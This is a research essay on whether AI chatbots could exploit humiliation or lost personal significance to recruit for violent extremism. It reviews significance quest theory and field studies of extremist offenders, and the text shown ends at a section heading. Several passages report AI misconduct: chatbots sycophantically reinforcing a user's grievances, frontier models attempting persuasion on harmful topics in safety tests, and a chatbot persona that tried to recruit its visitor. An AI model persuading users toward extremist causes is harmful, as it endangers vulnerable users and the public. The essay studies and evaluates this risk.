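# Can personalized AI persuasion exploit losses of personal significance to recruit for extremism?

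## The question and the argument behind it

Humiliation, rejection or failure can leave people feeling that they do not matter. According to significance quest theory, a psychological account of why people turn to terrorism, that feeling makes violent causes more attractive because they promise to make their followers matter again. A human recruiter who knows of such a loss can exploit it. Researchers and officials now ask whether an AI chatbot could too, either because someone has set it up to recruit or because it gradually starts encouraging a bitter user without anyone planning it.

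Much of the worry is that conversations with chatbots have no audience. On social media, other users can argue with an extremist post, and moderators or police can find it. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes a chatbot conversation as a closed loop in which a user can return to the same grievance repeatedly with nobody there to disagree, while the program adapts to the user's views and mood and, increasingly, stores details from earlier conversations. Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against terrorist content online, similarly argues in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026) that private conversations with AI have fewer of the checks and balances found on other platforms.

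Many people now have such conversations. Dukić and colleagues count more than 100 services that offer companion chatbots, built to act as a friend or partner over many conversations, and note that mainstream chatbots have adopted some of the same features. Among American teenagers, 64% have used a chatbot and 28% do so every day, according to Pew survey figures in IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Teenagers' use matters here because children and young people have a recurring role in recent terrorism, according to Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for Parliament. His report *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026) also lists lone-actor plots and personal grievances among the recurring features.

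All this concerns opportunity. Whether those conversations move a person towards violence is a separate question, which safety testing long overlooked. Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that previous work had concentrated on operational help, such as attack planning, propaganda and weapons. Rice's team wanted to know what happens earlier, while a person's motive to do harm is still forming.

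### The terms

*'Radicalization' and 'violent extremism'*, a teaching resource from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), notes that there is no universally agreed definition of violent extremism. A workable definition is the pursuit or acceptance of violence for a political, religious or other ideological goal. Radicalization is the process by which a person's beliefs, feelings or conduct move towards violent extremism. Dukić and colleagues define radicalization more broadly, including people who come to adopt conspiracy theories and treating support for violence as something that follows only in some cases. A chatbot that confirms a conspiracy theory can therefore score as a radicalization risk in their tests even when violence never comes up.

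Recruitment means bringing a person to join, serve or act for a violent cause, which goes further than changing their opinion. In law, it also requires a recruiter. Article 6 of the European convention on preventing terrorism, which the Council of Europe (2013) reviewed, defines recruitment as soliciting another person to commit or take part in a terrorist offence, or to join a group. A chatbot that encourages a user unprompted does not fit that definition well, because no human has solicited anybody, but the user may still join, serve or act for a violent cause.

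Persuasion is changing what a person believes, feels or intends through communication, without force or payment. People can come to believe in a cause without ever doing anything for it, so evidence of persuasion is not enough to show recruitment.

Current chatbots run on large language models, statistical systems that learn patterns from masses of text and write answers by predicting one word after another. Their output depends heavily on the user's input. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) notes that even a chatbot posing as Osama bin Laden will supply a recipe for lemon sponge if asked. Many models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

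### Five premises

Stated as a single fear, the worry is hard to test. It becomes more tractable as an argument with five premises:

1. Significance loss, meaning an event or condition that lowers a person's sense of mattering, makes people more open to violent extremism.
2. Fitting a message to the person makes AI more persuasive.
3. An AI can make a person feel significant and tie that feeling to a cause.
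4. The resulting change is large and lasting enough to lead some people to join or act.
5. Models will do this, because someone directs them to or because they drift into it.

Other researchers have made similar arguments. The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) describes a model that combines psychological theories of radicalization with knowledge of recommendation algorithms, generative AI and botnets. The model is theoretical, so its steps need testing, just as these five premises do.

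The argument fails if premise 4 or 5 is false, even if the psychology is sound. Evidence against premise 1 or 2 would change who is at risk and why, but would leave open whether AI can recruit at all. If significance loss made no difference to anyone's openness to violence, a chatbot might still recruit people, but humiliated users would be in no special danger and their loss would give it nothing to exploit. If a message written for one person worked no better than a good general one, information about a user's divorce or dismissal would not make the model more persuasive, but it might still be persuasive enough to do harm.

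Premise 3 contains two claims, and the first could be true without the second. The first is that a chatbot can make a lonely person feel valued, which plenty of harmless conversation does. The second is that it can convince that person that they matter *because* they serve a cause, which is harder. Feeling valued by a chatbot might even work against the cause, since the person may then have less need of a movement.

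### A deliberate recruiter, or an ordinary chatbot

In the deliberate form of the worry, a recruiter uses AI as a tool. Hall considers seven kinds of terrorist harm from generative AI, calls chatbot radicalization the most difficult, and sketches several ways recruiters might use AI. Propagandists could aim tailored narratives at susceptible individuals. Chatbots could question people, gauge their mood and pass suitable recruits to human radicalizers. The chatbot would have less to do in that arrangement, because a person takes over well before the step from talk to action.

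In *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, Allen (2025) examined what such "terrorist chatbots" would need to succeed. A capable group could build one, since criminals already have chatbots for fraud and hacking, and anyone can create a persona on a platform such as Character.ai. Hall found one there, posing as a senior Islamic State commander, that tried to recruit its visitor, although its maker seems to have meant it as satire or provocation. Reaching people is harder. Until these chatbots can seek out large numbers of people, users have to find them and keep following their lead, and the chatbots have to stay online despite takedowns by platforms and authorities. At the end of 2025, Allen judged purpose-built recruiters to be more a possibility than a reality.

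The unintended form involves no recruiter. An ordinary chatbot strengthens a user's grievance because agreement is what it tends to produce. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, draws the contrast as one between AI as an instrument and AI as an environment: the police could disrupt every extremist group on earth, and the agreeable chatbot would still be there. Varga adds that beliefs formed in this way may feel self-made to the person who holds them, because the chatbot reflects the user's own language and reasoning. (Varga's firm has built a product that monitors conversations with AI for signs of radicalization, so the author has a stake in the answer.)

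Psychiatrists have described a similar mechanism. In *folie à deux*, two people come to share a delusion, and *Technological folie à deux* (2025) applies the idea to chatbots and mental illness. The chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce each other. The user's maladaptive beliefs harden, and the user grows more attached to the chatbot and has less contact with other people. The paper is about illness, and applying the loop to ideology is a further step. *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), took that step early. It rated accidental acceleration of radicalization a more likely threat than AI-made propaganda, citing people's tendency to attribute human feelings to programs and the case of a man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 after long exchanges with a companion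 chatbot.

For a recruiter to deliberately exploit a personal loss, all five premises must hold and the model must carry out the recruiter's instructions. Models vary in how often they refuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 even the most cautious model tested attempted persuasion in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. Some months later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were near zero, while Google's Gemini had got worse. A recruiter can switch to a model that complies, or adapt one that anyone may download, so one product's refusals protect only against the use of that product.

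An ordinary chatbot can do harm even if fewer assumptions hold. Its answers become tailored without anyone planning it, because the user supplies personal details and the model uses them, though no one has yet shown that this makes the answers more persuasive. The user may also bring a cause they found elsewhere, in which case the model only has to agree that serving it would give their life a purpose. Refusal offers less protection here, because a user who complains about a former employer isn't asking for anything a model would normally refuse.

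But there is also no organization to offer the user comrades or a task. Premise 4 therefore becomes a stronger claim, that talking with a machine, plus whatever the user finds unaided, is enough to lead them to join or act.

### What would count as evidence

Attackers' biographies alone are weak evidence for premise 1, because many include humiliation but so do the lives of many people who never hurt anybody. Better evidence would come from comparing people who had suffered a loss with similar people who had not, or from an experiment that lowered some volunteers' sense of worth and measured whether their support for violence rose. If the groups did not differ, or if the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for other causes, the premise would be in doubt. Support for violence on a questionnaire would still be weaker evidence than conduct.

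Testing premise 2 requires a controlled comparison in which the same model argues the same case to two randomly chosen groups but has information about the people in only one. A larger change of mind in that group would support the premise, and equal changes would count against it. The kind of information also matters, because tailoring a message to someone's age or party is very different from tailoring it to a humiliation they have suffered.

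*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) ran a related comparison using AI agents instead of people. One agent tried to radicalize another, which reported its own attitudes every five turns. The effects were consistently stronger when the messages targeted beliefs that resonated with the second agent. Premise 2 still needs evidence that humans respond the same way.

Researchers could test whether chatbot users come to feel that they matter more by following them and a comparison group for weeks. Whether users also become attached to a cause is harder to study, because researchers cannot ethically encourage volunteers to become attached to a violent movement. They would have to use a harmless cause instead and then argue that the result also applies to violent ones. If users felt more valued but cared no more about the cause, half of premise 3 would be false.

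Sceptics have strong reasons to doubt premise 4. Varga cites research finding that the overwhelming majority of people with radical views never act on them, and Hall, setting out the case against new criminal laws, observes that people generate much harmful content online and little terrorism results. But the premise is only about *some* people. If one user in a million turned to violence because of a chatbot, there would be a hundred attackers among a hundred million users, and no experiment of ordinary size would detect the effect. A small average shift is therefore compatible with premise 4, though a change of opinion measured straight after a conversation is not enough to establish it.

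Shifts that last for months would be stronger evidence, and changes in conduct would be stronger still. Chat records would also be stronger evidence if they showed a person with no earlier commitment turning to violence as the conversations went on, and nothing else explained the change. According to Varga, the existing evidence consists mainly of case studies written after an attack. These studies leave out everyone who had similar conversations and did nothing. Dukić and colleagues also report that data linking such conversations to real-world action are limited.

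Premise 5 is the easiest to test directly, because researchers can run simulated conversations with models and read the replies. To test the deliberate form, they ask the model outright for extremist persuasion. Compliance supports the premise, and consistent refusal counts against it. To test for drift, they run long conversations in which the simulated user only voices a grievance, and check whether the model escalates by endorsing, strengthening or introducing an extremist interpretation of it.

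In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice found few studies of long conversations on these themes, even though safeguards can break down as a conversation gets longer. People also disagree about when sympathy becomes escalation. In the benchmark of 11 chatbots that Rice described to Jankowicz, a model fails a conversation if most of the judges say it failed, because the designers did not expect all the judges to agree.

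Tests of this kind measure what a model will attempt. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, which introduced FAR.AI's test, distinguishes attempts to persuade from success in changing minds. A high attempt rate therefore supports premise 5 but gives no evidence for or against premises 2 to 4.

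## What it means to lose significance

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues first developed significance quest theory to explain suicide terrorism. Attackers seemed to have many motives, such as ending a foreign occupation, defending a religion and giving in to social pressure. *Fully Committed* (Kruglanski, Chen and colleagues, 2009) proposed that all of these were attempts to restore significance, gain it or avoid losing it.

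The theory has since become a general account of human motivation. *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) defines the need for significance as the desire to have social worth, which people satisfy by living up to values they share with those whose respect they want. The paper describes the need as universal but, like hunger, not always pressing.

### How a loss could lead to violence

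Before people seek significance, something has to awaken the need for it. A loss can do this, through rejection, humiliation or failure, and so can a threatened loss, when people expect to lose their standing unless they act. In their research review, *The Underlying Mechanism Behind Quest for Significance*, Firdiani, Milla and Hudiyana (2025) mention Kruglanski's example of six Japanese pilots who were willing to die to avoid shame. The third trigger is a chance of gain, such as the prospect of becoming a hero. People who mainly want to avoid failure should react more to losses, and people who mainly want to advance should react more to opportunities.

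The need for significance then has to outweigh everything else the person cares about. Kruglanski (2018), in *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, compares this to extreme hunger. A moderately hungry person still avoids foul or unhealthy food, but a starving person will eat anything. Similarly, a strong enough need for significance can override concern for safety and comfort, and the person starts to consider acts they would once have ruled out.

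Unlike hunger, a feeling of insignificance has no obvious remedy. People learn from those around them what earns respect, such as joining the army, running a company or winning a beauty contest. An extremist narrative names a cause and an enemy, and presents violence against that enemy as the way to matter. A network of people whose opinion counts, such as friends or relatives, makes the narrative believable and gives status to those who act on it. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues (2018), in *The Making of Violent Extremists*, add that the network makes the narrative seem morally acceptable.

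Need, narrative and network give the 3N model its name.

### Are all three parts necessary?

*From Oppression to Violence* (2018) calls the three elements necessary for radicalization. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* (2025) requires a narrative but says only that a network must "typically" support it. This disagreement matters for chatbots because a chatbot can produce a narrative much more easily than it can produce a group of comrades.

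If each part is necessary, removing any one of them prevents violence, however strong the other two are. If the parts add up, a very strong need could make up for a missing network. A middle possibility is that a need for significance leads to violence more often when the people around someone approve of it, but can occasionally do so without their approval.

It is hard to argue that people must fully accept a violent group's narrative before they join. *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups* (2021) notes that many terrorists are not completely radicalized, and the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman has argued that some attackers go along because they cannot betray their friends.

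Lone attackers appear to have no network, which is a problem for the claim that a network is necessary. In *The Socio-Ideological Means Model of Radicalization*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Kruglanski, Ellenberg (2025) responds by counting imagined networks, such as the Knights Templar for the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik and the great thinkers of history for Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. But if imagined comrades count, hardly anyone lacks a network, and saying that one is necessary no longer rules anything out. It would also be very easy to claim that a chatbot had supplied one.

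Ellenberg originally planned to test the effects of narrative and network separately in experiments. Participants read two messages, one appealing to their political values and one describing what a community sharing their cause supported. One message favoured voting in the 2024 American election and the other boycotting it. Ellenberg expected ambitious people to follow the message that appealed to their values, and a large or prestigious community to persuade people to take its side. None of the four experiments produced a significant effect, and four further studies did not support the hypotheses either.

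Ellenberg concluded that narrative and network cannot be separated in practice and that the need comes first. The null results are weak evidence for this, because a short message may not be enough to change anyone's mind about voting. The middle possibility seems the most plausible. It fits the finding stated in the title of Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019), *Social Context Moderates the Effects of Quest for Significance on Violent Extremism*, and does not require every attacker to have the need, the narrative and the network.

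### Humiliation, shame and related experiences

Several more familiar experiences can cause significance loss or accompany it, but each can also occur without it.

Humiliation involves being degraded by someone else, as when a manager mocks an employee in front of the team. An employee who doesn't respect the manager or the team may be angry without feeling any less worthy. People can feel shame without anyone degrading them. For example, a father who has gambled away the family's savings can feel it before anyone finds out. Social exclusion means being left out by others, as when classmates start a group chat without one pupil, though a pupil with close friends elsewhere may hardly mind. Relative deprivation is the belief that one gets less than one deserves compared with others. A well-paid engineer can feel deprived in this way after learning that a new colleague earns more.

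Low self-esteem is a poor opinion of oneself, and even a surgeon whom everyone admires can have it. Kruglanski and colleagues also describe people who could have high self-esteem but low social worth, such as a suffragette in the 1920s or an immigrant whose new country does not value what the old one did.

These examples show that the definition is a little loose. In 2018 Kruglanski described significance as respect in one's own eyes and in the eyes of people one reveres, while the 2022 definition concerns social worth. The suffragette respects herself, and her fellow campaigners presumably respect her too. Whether she lacks significance depends on whose respect she needs, which is hard for a researcher to establish.

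People can also feel a loss of significance on behalf of a group. A man dismissed from his job suffers a personal loss, but a man with a secure job may still feel degraded when he watches soldiers abuse people of his religion. According to Kruglanski, militant propagandists typically appeal to this second kind of loss, while personal failures may have nothing to do with any collective cause.

An appeal to group humiliation requires little private information, because the recruiter only has to know the listener's group. To exploit a personal loss, such as losing a job or a divorce, the recruiter must also convince the person that their misfortune is part of the group's humiliation. If knowing someone's history gives a chatbot any advantage, it is probably in making that connection.

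### Lacking significance and craving it

The quest for significance is the active desire to gain or regain significance, and people can have it without having lost anything. A celebrated athlete may feel highly valued and still want more recognition. Loss also doesn't always produce this desire. A man who has been out of work for years may feel worthless and no longer want anyone's admiration.

In the theory, people act because they crave significance, so a loss matters only if it produces that craving. The premise that significance loss makes people more open to violent extremism therefore assumes both that the loss produces a craving and that the craving increases this openness. A user who tells a chatbot that life feels worthless has revealed a loss, but not whether they want to do anything to matter again.

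One proposed explanation for why a craving for significance favours extreme views is need for closure, the desire for a firm answer and an end to uncertainty. Failure or humiliation makes people doubt what they believed about themselves, and because the doubt is unpleasant, they look for certainty. Extremist narratives provide it by dividing the world into good and evil and prescribing what to do, and close-knit groups provide it through strict rules. Need for closure could attract someone to both the narrative and the network, which is one reason why Kruglanski and colleagues call the parts of their model "only partially independent". Firdiani and colleagues cite work by the psychologist David Webber and others in which humiliation and shame increased the need for certainty.

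A liking for simple answers might instead be a lasting trait that affects how people respond to a loss. This would fit a survey in *From Relatedness Frustrated to Violent Extremism* (Waterschoot and Roets, 2025), which found that aggression and violent extremist attitudes were more closely linked among people who believed that knowledge is simple. That belief is close to wanting a firm answer, though not quite the same. If losses create the need for closure, almost anyone could be more receptive to extremism for a while after a humiliation, whereas a trait would concentrate the danger in fewer people. In either case, need for closure cannot by itself explain why someone chooses violence, because a strict religious order also offers certainty.

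### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a humiliated person who withdraws. Kruglanski and colleagues allow for this, arguing that people who see no way to matter may despair or even kill themselves. They cite the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who linked rising suicide among less educated white Americans to a loss of dignity and pride as well as money. They also note that people who see success as an aspiration tend to try less hard after failing, because they no longer expect to succeed.

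Firdiani and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a study of Palestinian suicide attackers, in which those who had suffered a loss doubted their abilities and were unwilling to attempt high-value attacks. Kruglanski instead reports that, in the same study, attackers driven by loss, a strong desire for gain or both caused more casualties. The two summaries are hard to reconcile because Kruglanski combines loss and gain into one measure of intensity, while Firdiani and colleagues separate them.

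Withdrawal is compatible with the theory only because the theory includes a further variable, how likely the person thinks they are to matter again. Researchers would have to measure that expectation beforehand, because otherwise both violence and withdrawal could count as confirmation. Kruglanski argues that raising the expectation should strengthen the quest for significance. If so, someone who has given up might still respond to a recruiter who offered a believable way to matter again.

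Loss alone does not easily explain why successful people join for glory. Osama bin Laden was educated and well off, yet he chose exile and armed struggle. Marwan Abu Abeida, a 20-year-old Iraqi militant, told *TIME* magazine that the day he made the list of suicide bombers was the happiest of his life. The theory explains such people as motivated by the chance to gain significance. That is reasonable, but it means that looking for losses will miss some recruits. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because Kruglanski and colleagues say that what matters is the gap between a person's actual and desired significance, and every ambitious person has such a gap.

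Only three of the 24 articles that Firdiani and colleagues reviewed examined significance gain, and their results conflict. In one experiment, Americans described a time when they or their group had been respected, while a comparison group described a television show. Remembering respect weakened support for violent extremism, especially among people with an obsessive passion for a cause. But the reviewers point out that remembering respect is closer to having significance than to being offered a chance to gain it, so the experiment did not really test whether such a chance draws people to extremism.

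The third case, a person who regains significance through charity or sport, fits the theory best. Kruglanski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dutch adults rated how much their friends and family valued volunteering. The researchers then frustrated some of them as they pursued a goal. The frustrated participants whose friends and family valued volunteering were the most willing to help refugees. ISSEP's *Living on the Edge*, an essay by proponents of the theory, finds the same single-minded devotion in extreme athletes and workaholics as in political radicals.

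Some rehabilitation programmes for extremists build on the idea that one route to significance can replace another. If that is right, people who find a peaceful route should become less interested in violence. If they became valued volunteers but supported violence as strongly as before, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

### Does the theory explain too much?

Almost any motive can be described as a quest for significance. Kruglanski treats revenge as a way to restore significance, devotion to a leader as a way to earn the leader's approval, and a fighter's salary as a way to win the family's gratitude. Ellenberg finds the same need behind fear of death, self-doubt and the wish for adventure, romance or escape. Because the concept is so broad, an investigator who reads an attacker's chat history will nearly always find a loss that seems to explain the attack.

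Kruglanski and others have also applied the theory to romantic love, which they treat as a means of gaining significance. Fowers (2026) objects that love is part of what makes a person significant rather than a means to it, and finds thin evidence for the theory's account of love. The same doubt applies to violence, since a person may want revenge for its own sake. Feeling significant afterwards would not show that significance was the goal.

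Extremists' own accounts of why they joined do not settle whether they were seeking significance. When Kruglanski and two colleagues interviewed German neo-Nazis about what had attracted them to the movement, significance came up in fewer than half of the cases, while ideology, or their network's support for it, came up in nearly 80%. Kruglanski replies that people are often unaware of the causes of their behaviour and that admitting to a quest for significance sounds vain. Both points are fair, but if interviewees who mention significance count as support for Kruglanski's theory and those who don't are assumed to be unaware of their motive, the interviews cannot test the theory. A simpler reading is that ideology and friends drew the neo-Nazis in.

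Defenders' better answer is that the theory predicts in advance who will react and when. People with a strong quest for significance should react most, after a loss of significance or an opportunity to gain it, and in the direction their group values. In another experiment that Kruglanski and colleagues describe, researchers frustrated some American participants and then told them what other college-educated Americans thought about military intervention in Syria. Half read that most opposed it, and half that most supported it. Frustrated participants expressed more opposition to violence than participants who had not been frustrated if they read that most opposed intervention, and less if they read that most supported it.

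The experiment could have refuted the theory. The older frustration-aggression hypothesis originally held that frustration always leads to some form of aggression, which implies that frustrated people should have become more favourable to force whatever their peers thought. The experiment is good evidence that frustration makes people follow their group's norms, but much weaker evidence about terrorism, because supporting a government's military action is very different from joining an illegal armed group.

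Hameiri, Moore-Berg and Bruneau argue in *The Search for Significance Leads to Political Violence Only When...* that neither the theory nor its evidence yet adequately shows when the quest for significance turns violent. They propose that the missing condition is a feeling of being a victim. That would explain why so many people who want to matter never consider violence, and it would make a chatbot that encourages users to feel like victims more worrying than one that only praises them.

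The theory is therefore most useful when researchers measure its variables first and then see who moves towards violence. It is too flexible to explain much about a single attacker whose life story is already known.

### How researchers measure significance

There is little agreement on what to measure. Kruglanski and colleagues have a six-item scale for the quest for significance, with statements such as "I wish I could be more respected." High scorers tend to be more ambitious and narcissistic, but also more depressed and less satisfied with life. Jasko and colleagues measured the quest with items such as "I feel ashamed of myself", but Firdiani and colleagues object that these describe a loss rather than a quest. *Radicalization Leading to Violence* (Bélanger, Moyano and colleagues, 2019) tested the 3N model with a new scale of social alienation, developed with advice from police, intelligence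 officers and a former radical. Ellenberg used a scale of ambition. Other studies have relied on discrimination, unemployment, failed romances or a general sense of meaninglessness.

The choice of measure affects what a study can show. If researchers measure the quest for significance by asking people whether they feel worthless, and humiliated people score higher, they have shown that humiliation makes people feel worthless, as expected, but not whether it makes them crave significance. A confident, ambitious person would score high on Ellenberg's measure and low on Jasko's, so two studies could both report that the need for significance predicts extremism while describing almost opposite kinds of people.

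Experiments have a related weakness. Researchers typically ask volunteers to recall a humiliation, or arrange for them to fail at a task, then check the effect with a general mood questionnaire. Some do not check at all. A lower mood shows that the volunteers felt bad, but not that they felt they did not matter.

Firdiani and colleagues' review covers 69 studies from 24 articles. Forty were surveys or other comparisons at a single point in time, 28 were experiments, and one followed people over time. None tested threatened loss as a trigger, so the only support for it is theory and anecdotes such as the story of the Japanese pilots. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, another systematic review, covers 84 studies and also found wide variation in how researchers measured or manipulated need, quest, narrative and network. Any average across such studies therefore combines results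 for different things that share a name.

Waterschoot and Roets divided significance into three needs from self-determination theory: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (close connection with others). In their survey, frustrated relatedness stood out as a risk factor for violent extremist attitudes, while frustrated autonomy and competence added relatively little to the prediction. A survey cannot show that loneliness causes extremism. But if the pattern holds, some of what researchers call significance loss may be a lack of close relationships. In that case, a companion chatbot that made a user feel less alone would affect the risk differently from one that told the user they were important.

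## Field evidence on humiliation, loss and political violence

Field researchers have asked whether loss makes people more likely to become extremists, and whether it makes existing extremists more likely to turn violent. The second question is easier to study because courts and newspapers leave records of both violent and non-violent extremists, whereas the first requires comparing extremists with people who never became extremists. Most studies of real offenders therefore address the second question, but the first is the relevant one for a humiliated chatbot user with no extremist views.

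### Violent and non-violent offenders

Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016), in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, analysed records of 1,496 people who had radicalized in the United States, most of them far-right, far-left or Islamist. These people had committed an ideological crime, joined a terrorist organization or associated with a group whose leader faced charges for ideological violence. In 62% of cases the offences were violent, such as murder, assault, armed robbery or kidnapping. The non-violent offences included tax fraud and money laundering. The study was one of the few tests of significance quest theory to measure behaviour, since earlier ones, including surveys of imprisoned militants by David Webber and others, had mostly measured attitudes.

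Coders worked from court documents, newspaper reports and other published sources. For economic loss, they recorded whether a person was out of work at the time, how steady their past employment had been and their social class. Averaging these gave a score from 0 to 1. Social loss meant trouble finding or keeping romantic relationships, friendships or both.

Both kinds of loss predicted violence. The odds of having been violent were 4.32 times as high for offenders with the highest economic score as for those with the lowest. The ratio fell to 2.81 once the researchers accounted for radical friends and relatives, age, education, criminal record and other characteristics. With the same adjustments, the odds were 3.45 times as high for offenders who had trouble in both romance and friendship as for those who had trouble in neither. Trouble in only one of the two made no statistically significant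 difference.

Odds ratios sound larger than the differences in probability they represent. If half of the offenders with no economic loss were violent, an odds ratio of 2.81 would mean that about 74% of those with the greatest loss were. This difference is substantial, but it compares the two extremes of economic loss, and the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted odds ratio of 4.32 runs from 1.85 to 10.09.

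The coders also looked for other losses, and the results were less favourable to the theory. The table shows each loss's unadjusted correlation with violence, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of people whose records lacked information about that loss.

| Loss | Correlation with violence | Missing records |
|---|---|---|
| Out of work | 0.12 | 57% |
| Irregular work history | 0.18 | 68% |
| Low social class | 0.20 | 55% |
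| Unmet aspirations | 0.23 | 90% |
| Romantic trouble | 0.16 | 76% |
| Trouble with friendships | 0.19 | 73% |
| Loss of social standing | 0.07 (not significant) | 86% |
| Expulsion from a group | −0.13 (not significant) | 86% |
| Traumatic event | 0.03 (not significant) | 87% |
| Abuse in childhood | 0.15 (not significant) | 92% |
| Abuse in adulthood | 0.20 | 92% |

Loss of social standing is the closest of these to the theory's definition of significance loss, but it had almost no connection with violence. People expelled from a group were, if anything, less often violent. Jasko and colleagues suggest that expulsion also cuts people off from the ideology and comrades that encourage violence, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the result. The study had only about 200 usable records for each of these two losses, so it could easily have missed a modest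 effect.

The economic score is a poor measure of loss. A man who has been poor all his life scores high without having lost anything, and the score does not reflect how he felt about his poverty. Poverty and loneliness could also lead to violence for reasons unrelated to significance. The researchers consider one such reason, that poor and lonely people feel less bound by society's rules, and think it unlikely because most of the violence took planning and effort. That argument rules out sheer impulsiveness, but having no job or partner to lose could still lead a person to carry out a carefully planned attack.

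Offenders' friendships were also associated with violence. Offenders whose close friends were radical but not violent had less than half the odds of violence of those with violent friends, while having radical relatives made no significant difference. Offenders with no radical friends were about as likely to be violent as those with violent friends. The researchers suggest that isolation may have deepened their feeling of insignificance, but the coding seems to record only that they had no *radical* friends, not that they were isolated. They also made up just 3% of the people with usable records on friendship, which is too few to conclude that a network is unnecessary.

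### Losses before and during radicalization

*Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* (Schuurman, Carthy and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison using more first-hand sources. It covered 206 right-wing and jihadist extremists, nearly all from Europe and North America, of whom 103 had planned, prepared or carried out terrorist violence and 103 had not. About a third of the comparison group did commit other violent crimes while radicalized, so the study concerns terrorism and not violence in general. Where they could, the researchers recorded each circumstance separately for the periods before and after radicalization began.

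Many early misfortunes were about equally common in both groups. Half of the terrorists had divorced parents, as did 48% of the comparison group. A parent or guardian had died for 10% of the terrorists and 9% of the comparison group, and about 5% of each group had been homeless before radicalizing. Drug or alcohol problems were slightly more common among the terrorists, at 28% against 23%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A criminal past was the main exception. Before radicalizing, 29% of the terrorists had committed violent crimes, compared with 15% of the comparison group.

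Larger differences appeared during radicalization. In that period, 72% of the terrorists were working or studying, compared with 86% of the comparison group. Forty-five percent had a relationship, against 63%, and 15% had a child, against 34%. The terrorists were also more socially isolated. Among those with a partner, 33% of the terrorists and 25% of the others went through a breakup, but the difference was not statistically significant. A breakup is one of the clearest examples of significance loss in the data, but this comparison included only 111 people, so a real effect could have gone undetected.

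Schuurman and colleagues propose that misfortunes matter mainly once people interpret them through an extremist ideology. A man who loses his job may at first blame himself or bad luck. After he adopts the ideology, he may decide that a corrupt system took his job and that he need not accept this injustice. If they are right, people who have suffered losses are not especially likely to become terrorists until someone or something persuades them to see those losses differently.

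The data fit this idea but do not test it directly, because the researchers did not measure how people's interpretations of particular events changed. The best support comes from grievances, which they coded as feelings of injustice about politics, religion or personal life. Before radicalization, about half of each group had a grievance. During it, 99% of the terrorists and 95% of the comparison group did. Such a large increase suggests that people learn to see injustice as they radicalize, although some may have suffered new wrongs. But because nearly everyone in both groups had a grievance by then, having one cannot explain why only half of them turned to terrorism.

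The evidence that employment's effect changed over time is also weaker than it looks. The odds ratios for being in work or study were almost the same before radicalization (0.46) and during it (0.41). The researchers argue that employment protects people only after radicalization has begun, because only the later gap between the groups was statistically significant. But the earlier gap probably missed significance because only 21 people were out of both work and education at that stage. The change for relationships is more convincing, with the odds ratio falling from 1.01 (essentially no difference) to 0.48. However, someone preparing an attack may withdraw from other people, so being single could be a result of the turn to violence.

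If the reinterpretation hypothesis is right, a chatbot is more dangerous when it agrees that an enemy group was behind a user's dismissal than when it only has information about the dismissal.

### Selection, memory and missing records

Neither comparison includes anyone who stayed out of extremism. Suppose losing a job doubled everyone's chance of becoming an extremist but did not affect whether extremists became violent. Violent and non-violent extremists would then have equally high rates of job loss, and comparing them would not reveal its effect. Schuurman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their null results therefore do not refute the premise that significance loss makes people more open to extremism. The positive results from the American offenders do not establish it either, since a loss could make existing extremists more dangerous without creating new ones.

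Studying only extremists can also hide a real effect of loss on violence. If some people become extremists after a painful loss and others because they are unusually fervent believers, extremists without a loss will tend to be the fervent ones. If fervour also leads to violence, it will raise the rate of violence among those without a loss, and loss will seem to matter less than it does.

The choice of a comparison group can also create differences. Schuurman and colleagues sensibly preferred people who had left extremism, because someone still active might attack later. But parents may be more likely to leave, in which case the comparison group would contain more parents whether or not having children prevents terrorism.

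Memory may also have distorted the evidence in the European and American study, which drew on interviews for 37 people and autobiographical writing for 56. Former extremists tell their life stories after years of explaining them through an ideology. If radicalization teaches people to see old disappointments as injustices, as the reinterpretation hypothesis holds, their later accounts will exaggerate how much those disappointments mattered at the time. That would make some of the evidence for the hypothesis less reliable. Police files, which the researchers had for 19 people, depend less on the extremist's own account, but investigators compile them to support a prosecution.

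The American database lacked more than half of the records on each economic measure and about three-quarters of those on relationships. Jasko and colleagues filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which generates plausible values for missing data from what is known about each person. They produced 25 completed versions of the data, analysed each and pooled the results. Their main analysis excluded any loss with more than 80% of its records missing, so it does not cover abuse or lost social standing.

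As a check, they also treated every unrecorded loss as one that had not happened, and the pattern of results stayed the same. However, this check does not correct for uneven reporting. Reporters probably investigate a bomber's private life more thoroughly than a tax evader's, so they would uncover more failed relationships among violent offenders even if both groups had equally many. A second check, limited to people whose records had at least some information about losses, gave the same pattern and is somewhat more persuasive.

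### Radical surroundings

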